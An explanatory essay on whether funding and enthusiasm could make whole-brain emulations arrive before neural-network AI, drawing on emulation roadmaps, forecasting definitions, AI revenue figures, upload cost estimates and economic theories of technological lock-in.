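# Can funding decide whether uploaded minds or other AI comes first?

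## What is the dispute, and which technologies are in it?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a human mind into a computer. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model of it and run the model, which should behave much as the original brain would. The running copy is called an upload. Nobody has made one yet. The idea has a long history in science fiction, but since the 1990s a small circle of economists, philosophers and AI researchers has treated it as a serious forecast.

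Some expected uploads to be the first machines with human-level minds, while others thought AI built by other means would get there much earlier. A related dispute is whether enough spending and enthusiasm could put uploads first even if they were far behind.

### What an upload would take

Writers on both sides cite the technical account in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The report distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. Suppose x(t) is the state of a brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. A rule f determines the next state from the inputs and the current state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns states into behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same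 outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. A program that had learned to imitate someone's conversation would be a simulation at best, however good the likeness, because an upload has to produce the words by the same internal steps as the brain.

No model of a real brain could meet this standard if it were applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies that start in almost identical states drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An upload that met it would soon differ from the original person, but only in ways that person might have changed anyway. Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish a mind emulation, which is detailed enough to produce some sort of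 mind, from a person emulation, which reproduces one particular mind and so is the only one of the two that is an upload.

To make an uploaded mind, engineers need a scan, a functional model and a computer. The scan has to record the brain's structure, including its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which and through what synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on another). The functional model is the set of equations that describe how each type of neuron and synapse responds to its inputs and changes over time. This report uses "update rules" to mean the part of the model that governs learning, which is how synapses change over minutes, days and weeks. Without the functional model, engineers would have a wiring diagram but wouldn't know what any of its components do. The computer has to be powerful enough to run the equations for an entire brain.

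Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned these requirements into a small forecasting model. It draws the unknown quantities at random to generate 100,000 scenarios, then counts how often each result comes up. In each scenario the upload arrives only when the slowest of the three components is ready, so spending money on a component that was not going to be last does not bring the upload forward. It is unclear which component will be last. Computing was last in 56 per cent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 and scanning in 8, but with an older set of data on computing power, neuroscience was most often last, at 51 per cent. Sandberg warns that the shares depend heavily on the model and that many of its inputs are his own guesses.

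Funding plays a surprisingly small part in Sandberg's exercise. He gives each project a budget of between a million and a billion dollars, which pays only for the computer. He says research funding, luck and the choice of method all affect how fast the neuroscience advances, but he sees no good way to estimate progress on such an open-ended problem, so he draws the date from a wide range of possibilities.

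### The rivals

The main rival to uploading is neural-network AI, the kind behind today's chatbots. Engineers train an artificial neural network, a large web of simple computing units that loosely resemble neurons, by adjusting the strengths of the connections in response to data until the network performs well. They don't copy an actual brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom describe such networks as products of computational neuroscience, the mathematical modelling of nervous systems. In these models, simplified neurons and learning rules can produce a system that learns and recognises patterns.

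Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, falls between a neural network and an upload. It uses some of the brain's working principles but doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain. It is part of the dispute because research on uploads may produce it before it produces an upload. Sandberg and Bostrom listed it among the benefits of emulation research, since partial results would be useful for pattern recognition and AI. Others object to emulation research for this reason. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, argues that a partial understanding of the brain is either too weak to bring uploads much closer or strong enough that AI developers would use it.

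### Where the uploads-first idea came from

In *If Uploads Come First*, published in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) described how uploaded minds could arrive before other AI. He supposes that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest design problems there is. Economic growth will keep producing faster computers regardless, so machines with the raw power of a brain may exist well before anyone knows how to program them to think. Meanwhile, neuroscientists may learn how small pieces of the brain behave, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, without understanding how the whole brain works. If engineers had a good enough model of each piece, and a way to record every piece's state and connections in one real brain, they could build a working copy of that brain without understanding it. Hanson compares this to porting software, where a programmer can move a program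 to a new machine without knowing how the program works, as long as she understands the language it is written in.

In Hanson's argument, funding for uploads is a result of AI being late, not a cause of it. Uploads would be productive workers, so investors could profit by paying to create them, and once that money began to flow, uploads would appear in large numbers. Hanson makes this conditional on there being no human-level AI. If other machines already did the work, investors would lose much of their reason to pay.

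In 1994, Hanson compared porting a brain with writing human-level software. He expected uploads first because copying a brain avoids the need to understand intelligence. Training a neural network is a third approach that also avoids much of that need, since engineers don't write the network's abilities by hand and can end up with a capable system whose workings they only partly understand.

The 2008 roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation was a formidable problem, but unusual in having a well-defined goal that engineers could perhaps reach by extending existing technology. They wrote that nobody had a clear measure of how far off success in AI was. Progress toward emulation could be easier to judge even if emulation were very far off. They presented the roadmap as a first draft and much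 of it as speculative.

Hanson returned to the subject in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em", short for emulation, is his word for an upload. According to Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, the book describes the uploads' world in detail, from the size of their cities to the music they might listen to. The article says uploads might become powerful because they could think faster on faster hardware and because it might be possible to copy them like any other file. Hanson was already known for this sort of work. The blog Slate Star Codex, in its *Book Review* (2016), quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, whose reaction to new research by Hanson is to call it impossible and then think about it for years.

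Some people wanted uploads to come first, regardless of how likely they thought that was, because a copied human mind seemed more predictable than an engineered one. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, called emulations "a relatively known quantity". They would start out with human values, and people could prepare institutions for them, whereas the designers of a powerful AI would have to get its values right themselves. She also argued that speed could help. If the leading project in an arms race were four years ahead and its uploads ran a thousand times faster than a brain, they would have four thousand subjective years to work out safety measures. Human values were not entirely reassuring, however, and her slide showed soldiers marching when she mentioned them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the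 Evolution of Superorganisms*, warned that copies of one person might form groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for the whole. Such groups could override human values, though they might also solve problems of global coordination.

### The exchanges of 2010

On 1 March 2010, a member of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI, argued for pursuing emulation as a hedge against dangerous AI. Tim Tyler, who wrote and made videos about machine intelligence, replied that emulation would probably come long after engineered AI. He thought more funding would not change that, and that spending money on emulation was like throwing it down the drain.

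Shulman answered that a personal estimate of what will happen does not settle where to put money, because that depends on the marginal effect, the difference that the next dollar makes. He asked whether Tyler would give more than a 90 per cent chance to engineered AI coming first, when people as able as Hanson disagreed and advances in basic science are so hard to predict. Shulman said that many on the forum would think that excessive without strong arguments, and that without very high confidence, where to put the next dollar remained an open question. Tyler said that he would go above 90 per cent. He respected Hanson on many topics but found his views on this one bizarre.

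Another participant objected that Tyler had shown only that emulation is hard, which nobody denied. He still needed to show that it is harder than understanding intelligence well enough to build it. The participant pointed out that an abacus is easier to build than Stonehenge, but that does not mean it came first. This seems right as far as it goes, since people can take a very long time to understand how to make something that is easy to make once they know how. Tyler replied by appealing to the history of engineering, in which aeroplanes did not begin as copies of birds.

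The word "miracle" comes from a different thread, in the comments on *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), a post criticising the Singularity Institute, the AI-safety organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One participant thought that new data in the coming decades might show emulation to be a far better way to protect humanity than research on "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to have safe goals. A commenter replied that this "would represent an incredible miracle". The commenter was apparently Tyler, because they went on to make the same comparison with birds and aeroplanes that Tyler makes in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, an essay under his own name.

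The miracle in that remark is the arrival of evidence that would favour emulation as a strategy. The commenter addresses the order of arrival only in the next reply, and more mildly, saying that machine intelligence was "much more likely to come first". If both threads are Tyler's, he described the odds in three ways that are not equivalent. Confidence of just over 90 per cent in AI leaves uploads almost a one-in-ten chance, which few people would call a miracle. He may have meant something much closer to certainty, but he never gave that figure.

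### Two claims that can both be true

These arguments mix two claims. One is that funding and enthusiasm can determine the order in which rival technologies arrive. The other is that only an improbable event could put uploads first. The claims sound like opposites, and people tend to treat evidence for one as evidence against the other.

Funding could make a large difference to uploading even if uploads had almost no chance of coming first. Suppose, using invented figures, that at present budgets uploads are sixty years away and human-level neural-network AI is ten years away. If a donor spent enough to triple the pace of all the work on uploads, they would arrive in twenty years instead of sixty, still ten years after the AI. The donor would need to speed up the work more than sixfold to reverse the order.

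More money could still help uploads even if their odds are low at today's budgets. Write p(m) for the probability that uploads come first if the world spends m on them. Shulman was asking how steeply p rises with m, which a low p today doesn't settle. Tyler's position was stronger, because he thought that uploads would come too late even with more funding. If p stays below 10 per cent at every realistic budget, then no such budget can add more than ten percentage points. But a smaller rise, such as from 2 per cent to 8, could still seem worth the money to someone who believes that human survival may depend on which technology comes first.

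Elsewhere on the forum, Shulman distinguished uncertainty about fixed facts, such as what algorithms for intelligence exist and how the technologies relate to one another, from uncertainty about how much a deliberate effort to change the outcome would achieve. Donors can influence the effort but not the facts. For example, if human-level AI is easy to reach by training networks, supporting uploads won't make it hard.

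Those who hoped for uploads were also not confident that anyone could make them come first. Salamon said this was the part of her talk she was least sure of. She thought donors would find it hard to influence hardware progress, but that computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and more research funding could help there. But better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI, and she left open whether they would speed up uploads or brain-like AI more.

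## What would count as arriving first?

Whether uploads can still come first depends on what counts as arriving. One possible standard is human-level capability, meaning that a machine can do what a person can do. Another is economic significance, meaning that people pay for its work on a large scale. A technology can meet one standard without meeting the other. A perfect upload that cost a million dollars an hour to run would think as well as a person, but almost nobody would hire it. Chatbots earn billions of dollars, but people still argue about whether they have reached human level.

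### Human-level capability

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, uses a demanding definition. An AI system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, as measured by 2025 performance, on at least 90 per cent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

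A much lower bar appears in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on a public forecasting website that now uses the milder term "weakly general AI". One system has to pass four tests:

- It must do well enough in a typed conversation to win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which chatbots try to pass as human.
- It must score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to.
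- It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem. This rules out four specialised programs packaged together.

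Neural-network AI is close to the lower bar and may already have cleared it. The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was still open in October 2025. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, claimed that only the 1980s Atari game was left, according to *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026), a second-hand summary of his social-media post. Mollick credited the other three tests to three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, but Metaculus requires one system to pass them all. A single newer model can probably pass those three, which would leave the Atari game as the main obstacle.

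In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey in April and May 2026, the median expert thought the panel would probably come to agree that a system meeting the demanding definition existed, but not until about 2050. During the survey, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Companies have released stronger models since then, but software is only one of the occupations the definition covers. Much of the disagreement about whether AI has reached human level is therefore about which of these definitions to use.

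Neither definition suits uploads well. An upload of an excellent tax lawyer would not also be an excellent actuary, translator and software engineer, so it would fail the Institute's test, as would every living person. A fairer test would be whether an upload can do the original person's job about as well, month after month. The Metaculus tests are easier to apply. The site describes them as easy for a typical college-educated person, so a good upload of such a person should pass, provided that it can learn, which the Atari game requires.

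### Which kind of brain copy?

The ability to learn is one of the differences between three things that people might call an emulated human brain.

The least ambitious milestone is a generic simulation, which has about as many model neurons as a human brain but doesn't reproduce anyone's wiring. Researchers came close in 2024, when a team ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips at about 1/120th of the speed of a real brain. These models usually keep long-term synapse strengths fixed, so even a much more realistic one might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Journalists could reasonably call a generic simulation the first human-scale brain simulation, but it couldn't hold a job or pass the Metaculus tests.

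A learning copy would start from a scan of a real brain and have update rules that let it form memories and learn skills. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Such a copy might be able to do paid work, and so could meet both standards for arriving, even if its personality drifted from the original's.

Only a faithful copy, one that stays recognisably the same person, would be an upload in the full sense. Small errors in the update rules could make the copy unlike the original but still coherent, much as drugs that act on the brain can alter mood and memory while leaving a person able to think and speak. An employer might not mind, but Salamon's safety case for uploads would be much weaker, since the copy might not keep the original's values.

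### Economic significance

The simplest measure of economic significance is what customers pay for the technology's work. Investment is a poor measure here because the dispute is partly about what investment can achieve. If investment counted, one rich enthusiast could make uploads economically significant just by funding them. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, but that money is investment, so it doesn't count towards economic significance.

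Any threshold for arrival is somewhat arbitrary, so it helps to have two. Reasonable choices are $10 billion in annual sales, the size of a substantial industry, and 1 per cent of world income, which is more than $1 trillion a year.

Neural-network AI has crossed the lower line. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so their total of $27 billion is approximate. Four quarters at that rate would bring in $108 billion, about a tenth of 1 per cent of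 world income. Even with other developers' sales added, that is still some way short of the higher line.

More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). So did over 30 per cent of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. $100,000 is a small bill for companies of that size, so the figures are better evidence of how widely firms use AI than of how much they depend on it.

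Customers also cover most of Anthropic's running costs. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Financial Express attributes $72.4 billion of this to a non-cash accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value. Its operating loss was only $693 million. OpenAI still has steep operating losses. Reports in September put its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at about $70 billion, but the company's own documents put it close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said the higher number included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships. At the end of November, annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street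 Journal for Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Growth may be slowing, but sales would have to collapse to fall below $10 billion a year.

No uploads exist yet, so they have earned nothing. Neural-network AI has already passed the $10 billion threshold, so it came first by that measure, and future funding can't change that. Uploads could still come first only by a threshold that neural-network AI hasn't reached, such as the Institute's definition of human-level capability or 1 per cent of world income.

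### The cost of running an upload

Even a finished upload might cost too much to be worth running. In 2026, a writer on LessWrong estimated that running one at the speed of a living brain would take about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations a second, enough to occupy some 200,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. The estimate assumes fairly detailed models of 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, with every synapse updated ten thousand times a second. Adding long-term learning would roughly double the arithmetic.

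However, neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average, so the program can leave a synapse alone until a signal reaches it. The writer thinks this would cut the arithmetic for the whole simulation by a factor of ten to fifty. Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips have to hold the current state of every synapse, which takes between 1 and 3.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the simulation would need about 12,500 to 44,000 of them. The writer assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

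| Case | Memory needed | H100-class chips | Cost per hour | Multiple of a $200 hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | 100 |
| Central | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | 200 |
| Pessimistic | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | 400 |

The two cheaper cases assume that engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses without doing harm, which nobody has shown for a detailed model of a brain.

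A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour. In the central case, an hour of the same person's uploaded time would cost an employer 200 times as much, or $40,000. The upload might run up to five times faster than a brain on the same chips, which would cut the cost of an hour's work to $8,000. That is still forty times the wage and above the Institute's cost limit, which is $1,000 an hour at this wage. For an upload running at the speed of a brain to match the wage, the rent on a chip would have to fall from $2 to one cent, which would take about fifteen years if rents halved every two years.

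The supply of chips also limits how many uploads could run. The writer uses a forecast of the equivalent of 40 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2026, which could run about 2,000 uploads in total. Working around the clock at $200 an hour, those uploads would earn about $3.5 billion a year, on chips that would rent for about $700 billion. Running them five times faster would raise their earnings to $17.5 billion, enough to cross the lower economic line, but only if the world stopped using AI chips for anything else.

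These figures are rough. The writer made the estimates with help from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which wrote most of the appendices with the detailed calculations. Nobody knows how much biological detail an upload needs, or how much time 20,000 chips would lose in passing signals to one another. The cost could be far lower if much of the detail is unnecessary. In 2020, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate was that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities. About fifteen H100s could perform that many, for $30 an hour. But a program that got the brain's results with less computation would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, and might not stay faithful to the person for long.

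The estimate also uses today's prices, so it counts heavily against an upload that arrives in the next few years, but much less against one that arrives in 2050 and runs on chips made then.

### Could uploads come second and still matter?

In a 2019 blog post, Hanson argued that uploads would find plenty of work even if other software had taken most human jobs before uploads arrived.

Hanson observes that new technologies often fail to drive out old ones. People still walk although they have cars, and still build with wood although they have steel. He argues that an old technology survives when the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies across uses. Mental work is extremely varied, and so are the people and programs that do it. He therefore expected software to replace human workers gradually, with people keeping many kinds of job for a long time.

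Humans have one disadvantage in almost every job, which is that their biological hardware hardly improves while computers keep getting better. Hanson conceded that this alone might quickly push people out of nearly all work. But uploads wouldn't have this disadvantage, because they would run on the same computers as their rivals. He expected uploads, once they became cheap, to take back many of the jobs that humans had recently lost. He also thought that brains integrate their knowledge unusually well, while engineers build software from separate modules, which is quicker but produces systems that go out of date sooner.

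The main way this picture could be wrong is if one research team discovers a few key insights and quickly builds a system better than everyone else's at almost all mental tasks. Hanson called this possible but "pretty crazy", because progress in computer science had mostly come in many modest steps.

In *The Age of Em* he put the unconditional chance that his analysis would be a useful guide to the future at 5 per cent or more. In the 2019 post he raised it to 80 per cent and offered to bet at even odds. He claimed, roughly, that within the first D doublings of the economy after uploads become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period when more than X per cent of world income pays for their work, and that his book will be a useful guide to that period. He didn't give values for D and X, although he said the book would still be relevant if uploads earned only 10 per cent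 of world income. The claim doesn't require uploads to arrive before other AI. It applies only once uploads are as cheap as the median worker, who earns far less than $200 an hour, so by the LessWrong estimate their cost would have to fall even further than it would to meet the wage test.

One objection is that other AI will have outclassed uploads by then. In *Lena, or the road not taken*, a 2026 essay on fiction about uploaded workers, Belkin points out that AI already does many of the jobs writers imagined for them, such as translating, driving vehicles and drafting reports. Belkin doubts there will ever be economic demand for simulated brains, because brains didn't evolve for modern office work, and compares using them to write code with using human brains for long division. The LessWrong writer adds that the 20,000 chips needed for one upload could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies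 of a leading AI model at once. At that ratio, sharing the same hardware doesn't help uploads much.

Hanson may have been right to doubt that a single team would suddenly invent a machine that could do everything. Several companies have built broadly capable models over several years, and none has taken over all mental work. But his argument also depends on artificial software remaining a collection of different tools with different weaknesses. That assumption looks much weaker than it did in 2019, now that the same model can translate a contract, write a program and summarise a meeting. People still do most of the world's paid mental work, so it is too early to say that variety offers no protection.

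The safest jobs for late-arriving uploads would be those in which the customer wants a particular person, such as a trusted adviser whose judgement nobody else can supply. These jobs would require a faithful copy, the hardest kind to make, because a learning copy whose personality had drifted wouldn't be good enough.

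## Can money and enthusiasm decide between rival technologies?

The obvious plan for people who still want uploads to come first, by one of the harder standards, is to spend more on them and persuade others to do the same. Whether this could work depends partly on facts about brains and computers, and partly on how much control people have over technology in general. Historians, sociologists and economists were arguing about that control long before anyone proposed uploading a mind.

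Much of the disagreement comes from people using "inevitable" in different senses. A technology might be certain to arrive eventually, but when it arrives could still depend on who funds the research. If two such technologies are both nearly ready, a modest grant might decide which comes first.

### Are inventions inevitable?

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention needs able people and the right existing ideas and devices. Able people are always around, so once the ideas and devices exist, somebody will combine them, as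 somebody was going to build a steamboat once there were boats and steam engines. In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* (1923), Ogburn added that new inventions appear more often as the stock of existing ones grows, so technology grows rather like money at compound interest.

Simultaneous discoveries are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. They are weaker evidence that inventions are inevitable, because a list of things people invented twice leaves out everything they never invented. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, illustrated the problem in the 1960s with a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. If they reach at random, two or more men will grab the same apple in about 264 cases, which represent simultaneous discoveries, but nobody will touch about 368 of the apples. A funder who sent three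 thousand men would leave only about 50 untouched, so money matters a good deal in this picture. However, Price's example assumes that every apple is within reach, and sending more men wouldn't help if an apple hung twenty feet up.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes a bolder claim about the long run, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposes that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If they neglect the direct route to a capability, they may reach it by another, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route easy enough to need only a tiny effort. Bostrom admits that the conjecture could be false, because some possible technology might be too difficult to develop however long people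 tried, or people might never get round to one they could have developed.

Even if Bostrom's conjecture is true, it does little to settle the dispute about uploads. He accepts that the choice of which research to fund can make some capabilities arrive sooner, and that the results may depend on the order in which they arrive. The conjecture is also about capabilities, and several technologies can provide the same capability. For example, neural-network AI could do a lawyer's work without anyone ever uploading a lawyer. Continuing a particular lawyer's mind in a computer would require an upload, but the conjecture includes no date for that.

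The physicist Michael Nielsen is much more sceptical about inevitability. In *Which Future?* (2026), he allows that the simplest technologies may have been close to inevitable. But the number of possible designs grows enormously as technology becomes more advanced, so he thinks people will never invent almost all of the possible technologies, however long they try. This is largely compatible with Bostrom's view, because it may be certain that somebody will build a thinking machine even if nobody ever tries most of the ways to build one.

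### Choice and competition

Sociologists who study the social shaping of technology put more weight on human choices. Their best-known case is the bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker examined in the 1980s. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and riding it took nerve. Many women and older men thought it was dangerous. The low-wheeled "safety" bicycle became the standard only as people came to agree on what a bicycle was for. The air-filled tyre was first meant to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists thought it was ridiculous until riders who used it started winning races.

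The bicycle shows that users and their quarrels can shape a technology's design. It is weaker evidence on whether a determined group could have made an inferior design win, since the safety bicycle really was safer and, with air-filled tyres, faster. The essay *No True Scotland* collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that history had more viable branches than people tend to assume. But it also raises the question of how far such cases apply to the modern world, where inventions spread quickly.

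Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and later joined Google DeepMind, tried to reconcile the two traditions. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as an insult, although it covers several claims that should be considered separately. One is that people build their politics into the things they make, as when planners gave Paris long straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach a riot. Technological momentum is the claim that a system becomes hard to abandon once people have built their lives around it, as Americans in spread-out cities have done with cars. A third claim is that people adopt technologies before they understand the effects, so unintended consequences shape history. The most ambitious claim is that some long-run trends continue almost regardless of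 what anyone wants.

According to Dafoe, researchers who study inventions close up usually conclude that people's choices matter most, while those who study whole centuries are more inclined to see an underlying direction. Both can be right, just as the wind causes ripples on the sea while the Moon causes tides.

Dafoe explains the long-run direction of technology by military and economic competition. A group can ignore a new technology, but if a rival uses it to get ahead, the group eventually has to adopt it or lose out. His main example is Japan, whose rulers brought gunmaking under central control in the seventeenth century and let it decline. Dafoe exaggerates when he says the country forgot the technology, since Japanese gunsmiths never entirely stopped work. But Japan did fall far behind, and for about two hundred years the sea protected it from the consequences. In 1853 an American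 squadron arrived with steamships and modern cannon, and within a generation Japan was industrialising as fast as it could. Dafoe also mentions Britain's local power companies, which suited the country's preference for local control. They lasted until around the Second World War, when the extra cost became too much and Britain moved towards a national grid.

If the same holds for machine minds, a preference for uploads would be a weak reason to expect them first. A government that preferred uploads could hold back other AI at home, but only while its rivals gained no serious advantage from such AI.

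Dafoe also doubts the general claim that early choices send technology down one path instead of another. He thinks it is probably an overstatement to say that electric cars, or wind and solar power, could have won decades ago with more investment. In his view, the path people took was usually the more practical one. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested more modestly that foresight and some costly early investment might have brought practical electric cars forward by five or ten years.

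Dafoe thinks funders can affect when a breakthrough happens within a certain window of time, but much less before or after it. Before computing was cheap, for example, even a brilliant team with plenty of money would have got limited results working on the main ideas behind neural networks. Once computing became very cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, and somebody was likely to find what worked.

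Deliberately trying to change the order in which technologies arrive is called differential technological development. Dafoe's simplest example is the seatbelt, which someone could in principle have invented before the car, since it needs no engine. He thinks the idea is important but hard to apply, because its supporters have to find two routes that are both workable with some extra effort, then predict which would have better consequences. He points out that knowing even one workable next step in a technology is valuable enough that people build businesses on it, so anyone who claims to know two should expect some scepticism.

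### Lock-in

Economists explain more exactly how a small early push can have lasting effects. They call a technology locked in when its early lead makes it hard to displace, whether or not it is the better one. The standard model comes from W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), in which buyers choose between two technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it.

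The buyers arrive one at a time. Each gets a fixed payoff that depends on her own taste, plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of the technology she picks. The bonus might come from experience, since manufacturers learn from earlier versions, or from compatibility. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on the economics, gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a company when more connecting lines use it.

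Suppose a buyer values A at a and B at b before counting any bonus, and that each earlier adopter adds r. If n<sub>A</sub> people have adopted A and n<sub>B</sub> have adopted B, she gets a + r·n<sub>A</sub> from one and b + r·n<sub>B</sub> from the other. She may prefer A, but she will still choose B if

n<sub>B</sub> − n<sub>A</sub> > (a − b)/r.

If she prefers A by 2 units and each adopter adds 0.1, she switches once B leads by more than 2/0.1 = 20 adopters. Now suppose that half of all buyers are like her and the other half prefer B by the same margin. They arrive in random order, so at first the lead drifts back and forth. Eventually one side gets 21 ahead, which takes 441 buyers on average. From then on everyone picks the leader, including those who would have preferred the other technology, so the lead keeps growing.

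A sponsor can do a lot here with a little money if it spends early. Without help, B has an even chance of winning. If its sponsor pays for ten adopters before anyone else arrives, B's chance rises to 74 per cent (31/42), and if the sponsor pays for 21, B is certain to win. If the sponsor instead waits until A is 100 adopters ahead, even a buyer who naturally prefers B is 8 units better off with A, because A's bonus is 10 units larger and her preference is worth only 2. The sponsor then has to pay more than 8 units to win her over, and more than 12 to win over a buyer who prefers A. Both payments rise by 0.1 units for each adopter A adds to its lead.

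Lock-in can also keep out a technology with more potential. In an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) considers what happens when all buyers have the same tastes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is worth 10 units plus 0.1 for each of its adopters, while B is worth 8 plus 0.3 for each of its own. With 100 adopters each, B would be worth 38 and A only 20. But the first buyer picks A because it is worth more at the time, and so does everyone after her. A sponsor could prevent this at the start by compensating seven early adopters of B, at a total cost of just under 8 units. After 100 people had adopted A, the sponsor would have to compensate 40, for a total of nearly 250 units.

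Arthur thought that something like this might have happened to steam cars. Petrol cars gained their decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Large manufacturers, such as Ransom Olds, then switched to petrol. In 1970 a NASA study estimated that a modern steam engine could weigh about as much as a conventional car engine and cost no more to fuel. Arthur is right to urge caution about such engineering claims, because steam cars never had the century of development that petrol cars had.

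Rival technologies sometimes coexist. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton. Arthur also notes that rivals may both survive if their improvements level off.

Nuclear power is a more detailed case. In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), Robin Cowan asked why most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, when many engineers thought other designs were better. His answer begins with the US Navy, which spent heavily on developing light-water reactors for submarines. Some of the same people then built one of the first American nuclear power stations, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, with a reactor adapted from a naval design. By the time electricity companies began to buy reactors in large numbers,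 light water had a long head start, and in most countries heavy-water and gas-cooled reactors never caught up. The lock-in was incomplete, since Canada stayed with heavy water and Britain stayed with gas for decades.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that markets often lock in an inferior technology. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they examined the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur had repeated a report that the rival Dvorak layout was 35 per cent faster. Liebowitz and Margolis found that much of the evidence came from a wartime navy trial in which August Dvorak was probably involved. A government-sponsored test in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. They also doubted that Betamax was better than VHS, the video format that beat it, because early VHS tapes could hold a whole film and early Betamax tapes couldn't. An online account, *Arthur's model of competing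 technologies with increasing returns*, still wrongly presents both cases as clear examples of lock-in to an inferior technology.

In later work, Liebowitz and Margolis said that a regrettable outcome is a market failure only if people at the time could have known about a better option and adopted it at a worthwhile cost. They argued that proven cases are very rare. The reactors Cowan studied are a better candidate than QWERTY, but nobody knows how cheap the other designs would have become with the same amount of development.

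However, the objection is mainly about whether the losing technology was better. Someone who wants uploads to come first is more concerned with whether an early push can decide the winner at all. If light-water and heavy-water reactors were about equally good, the Navy may still have decided which design the world got, without leaving it with a worse one. So Liebowitz and Margolis allow that sponsors might decide close races, but they give more reason to doubt that sponsors can win a race for a technology that is clearly behind.

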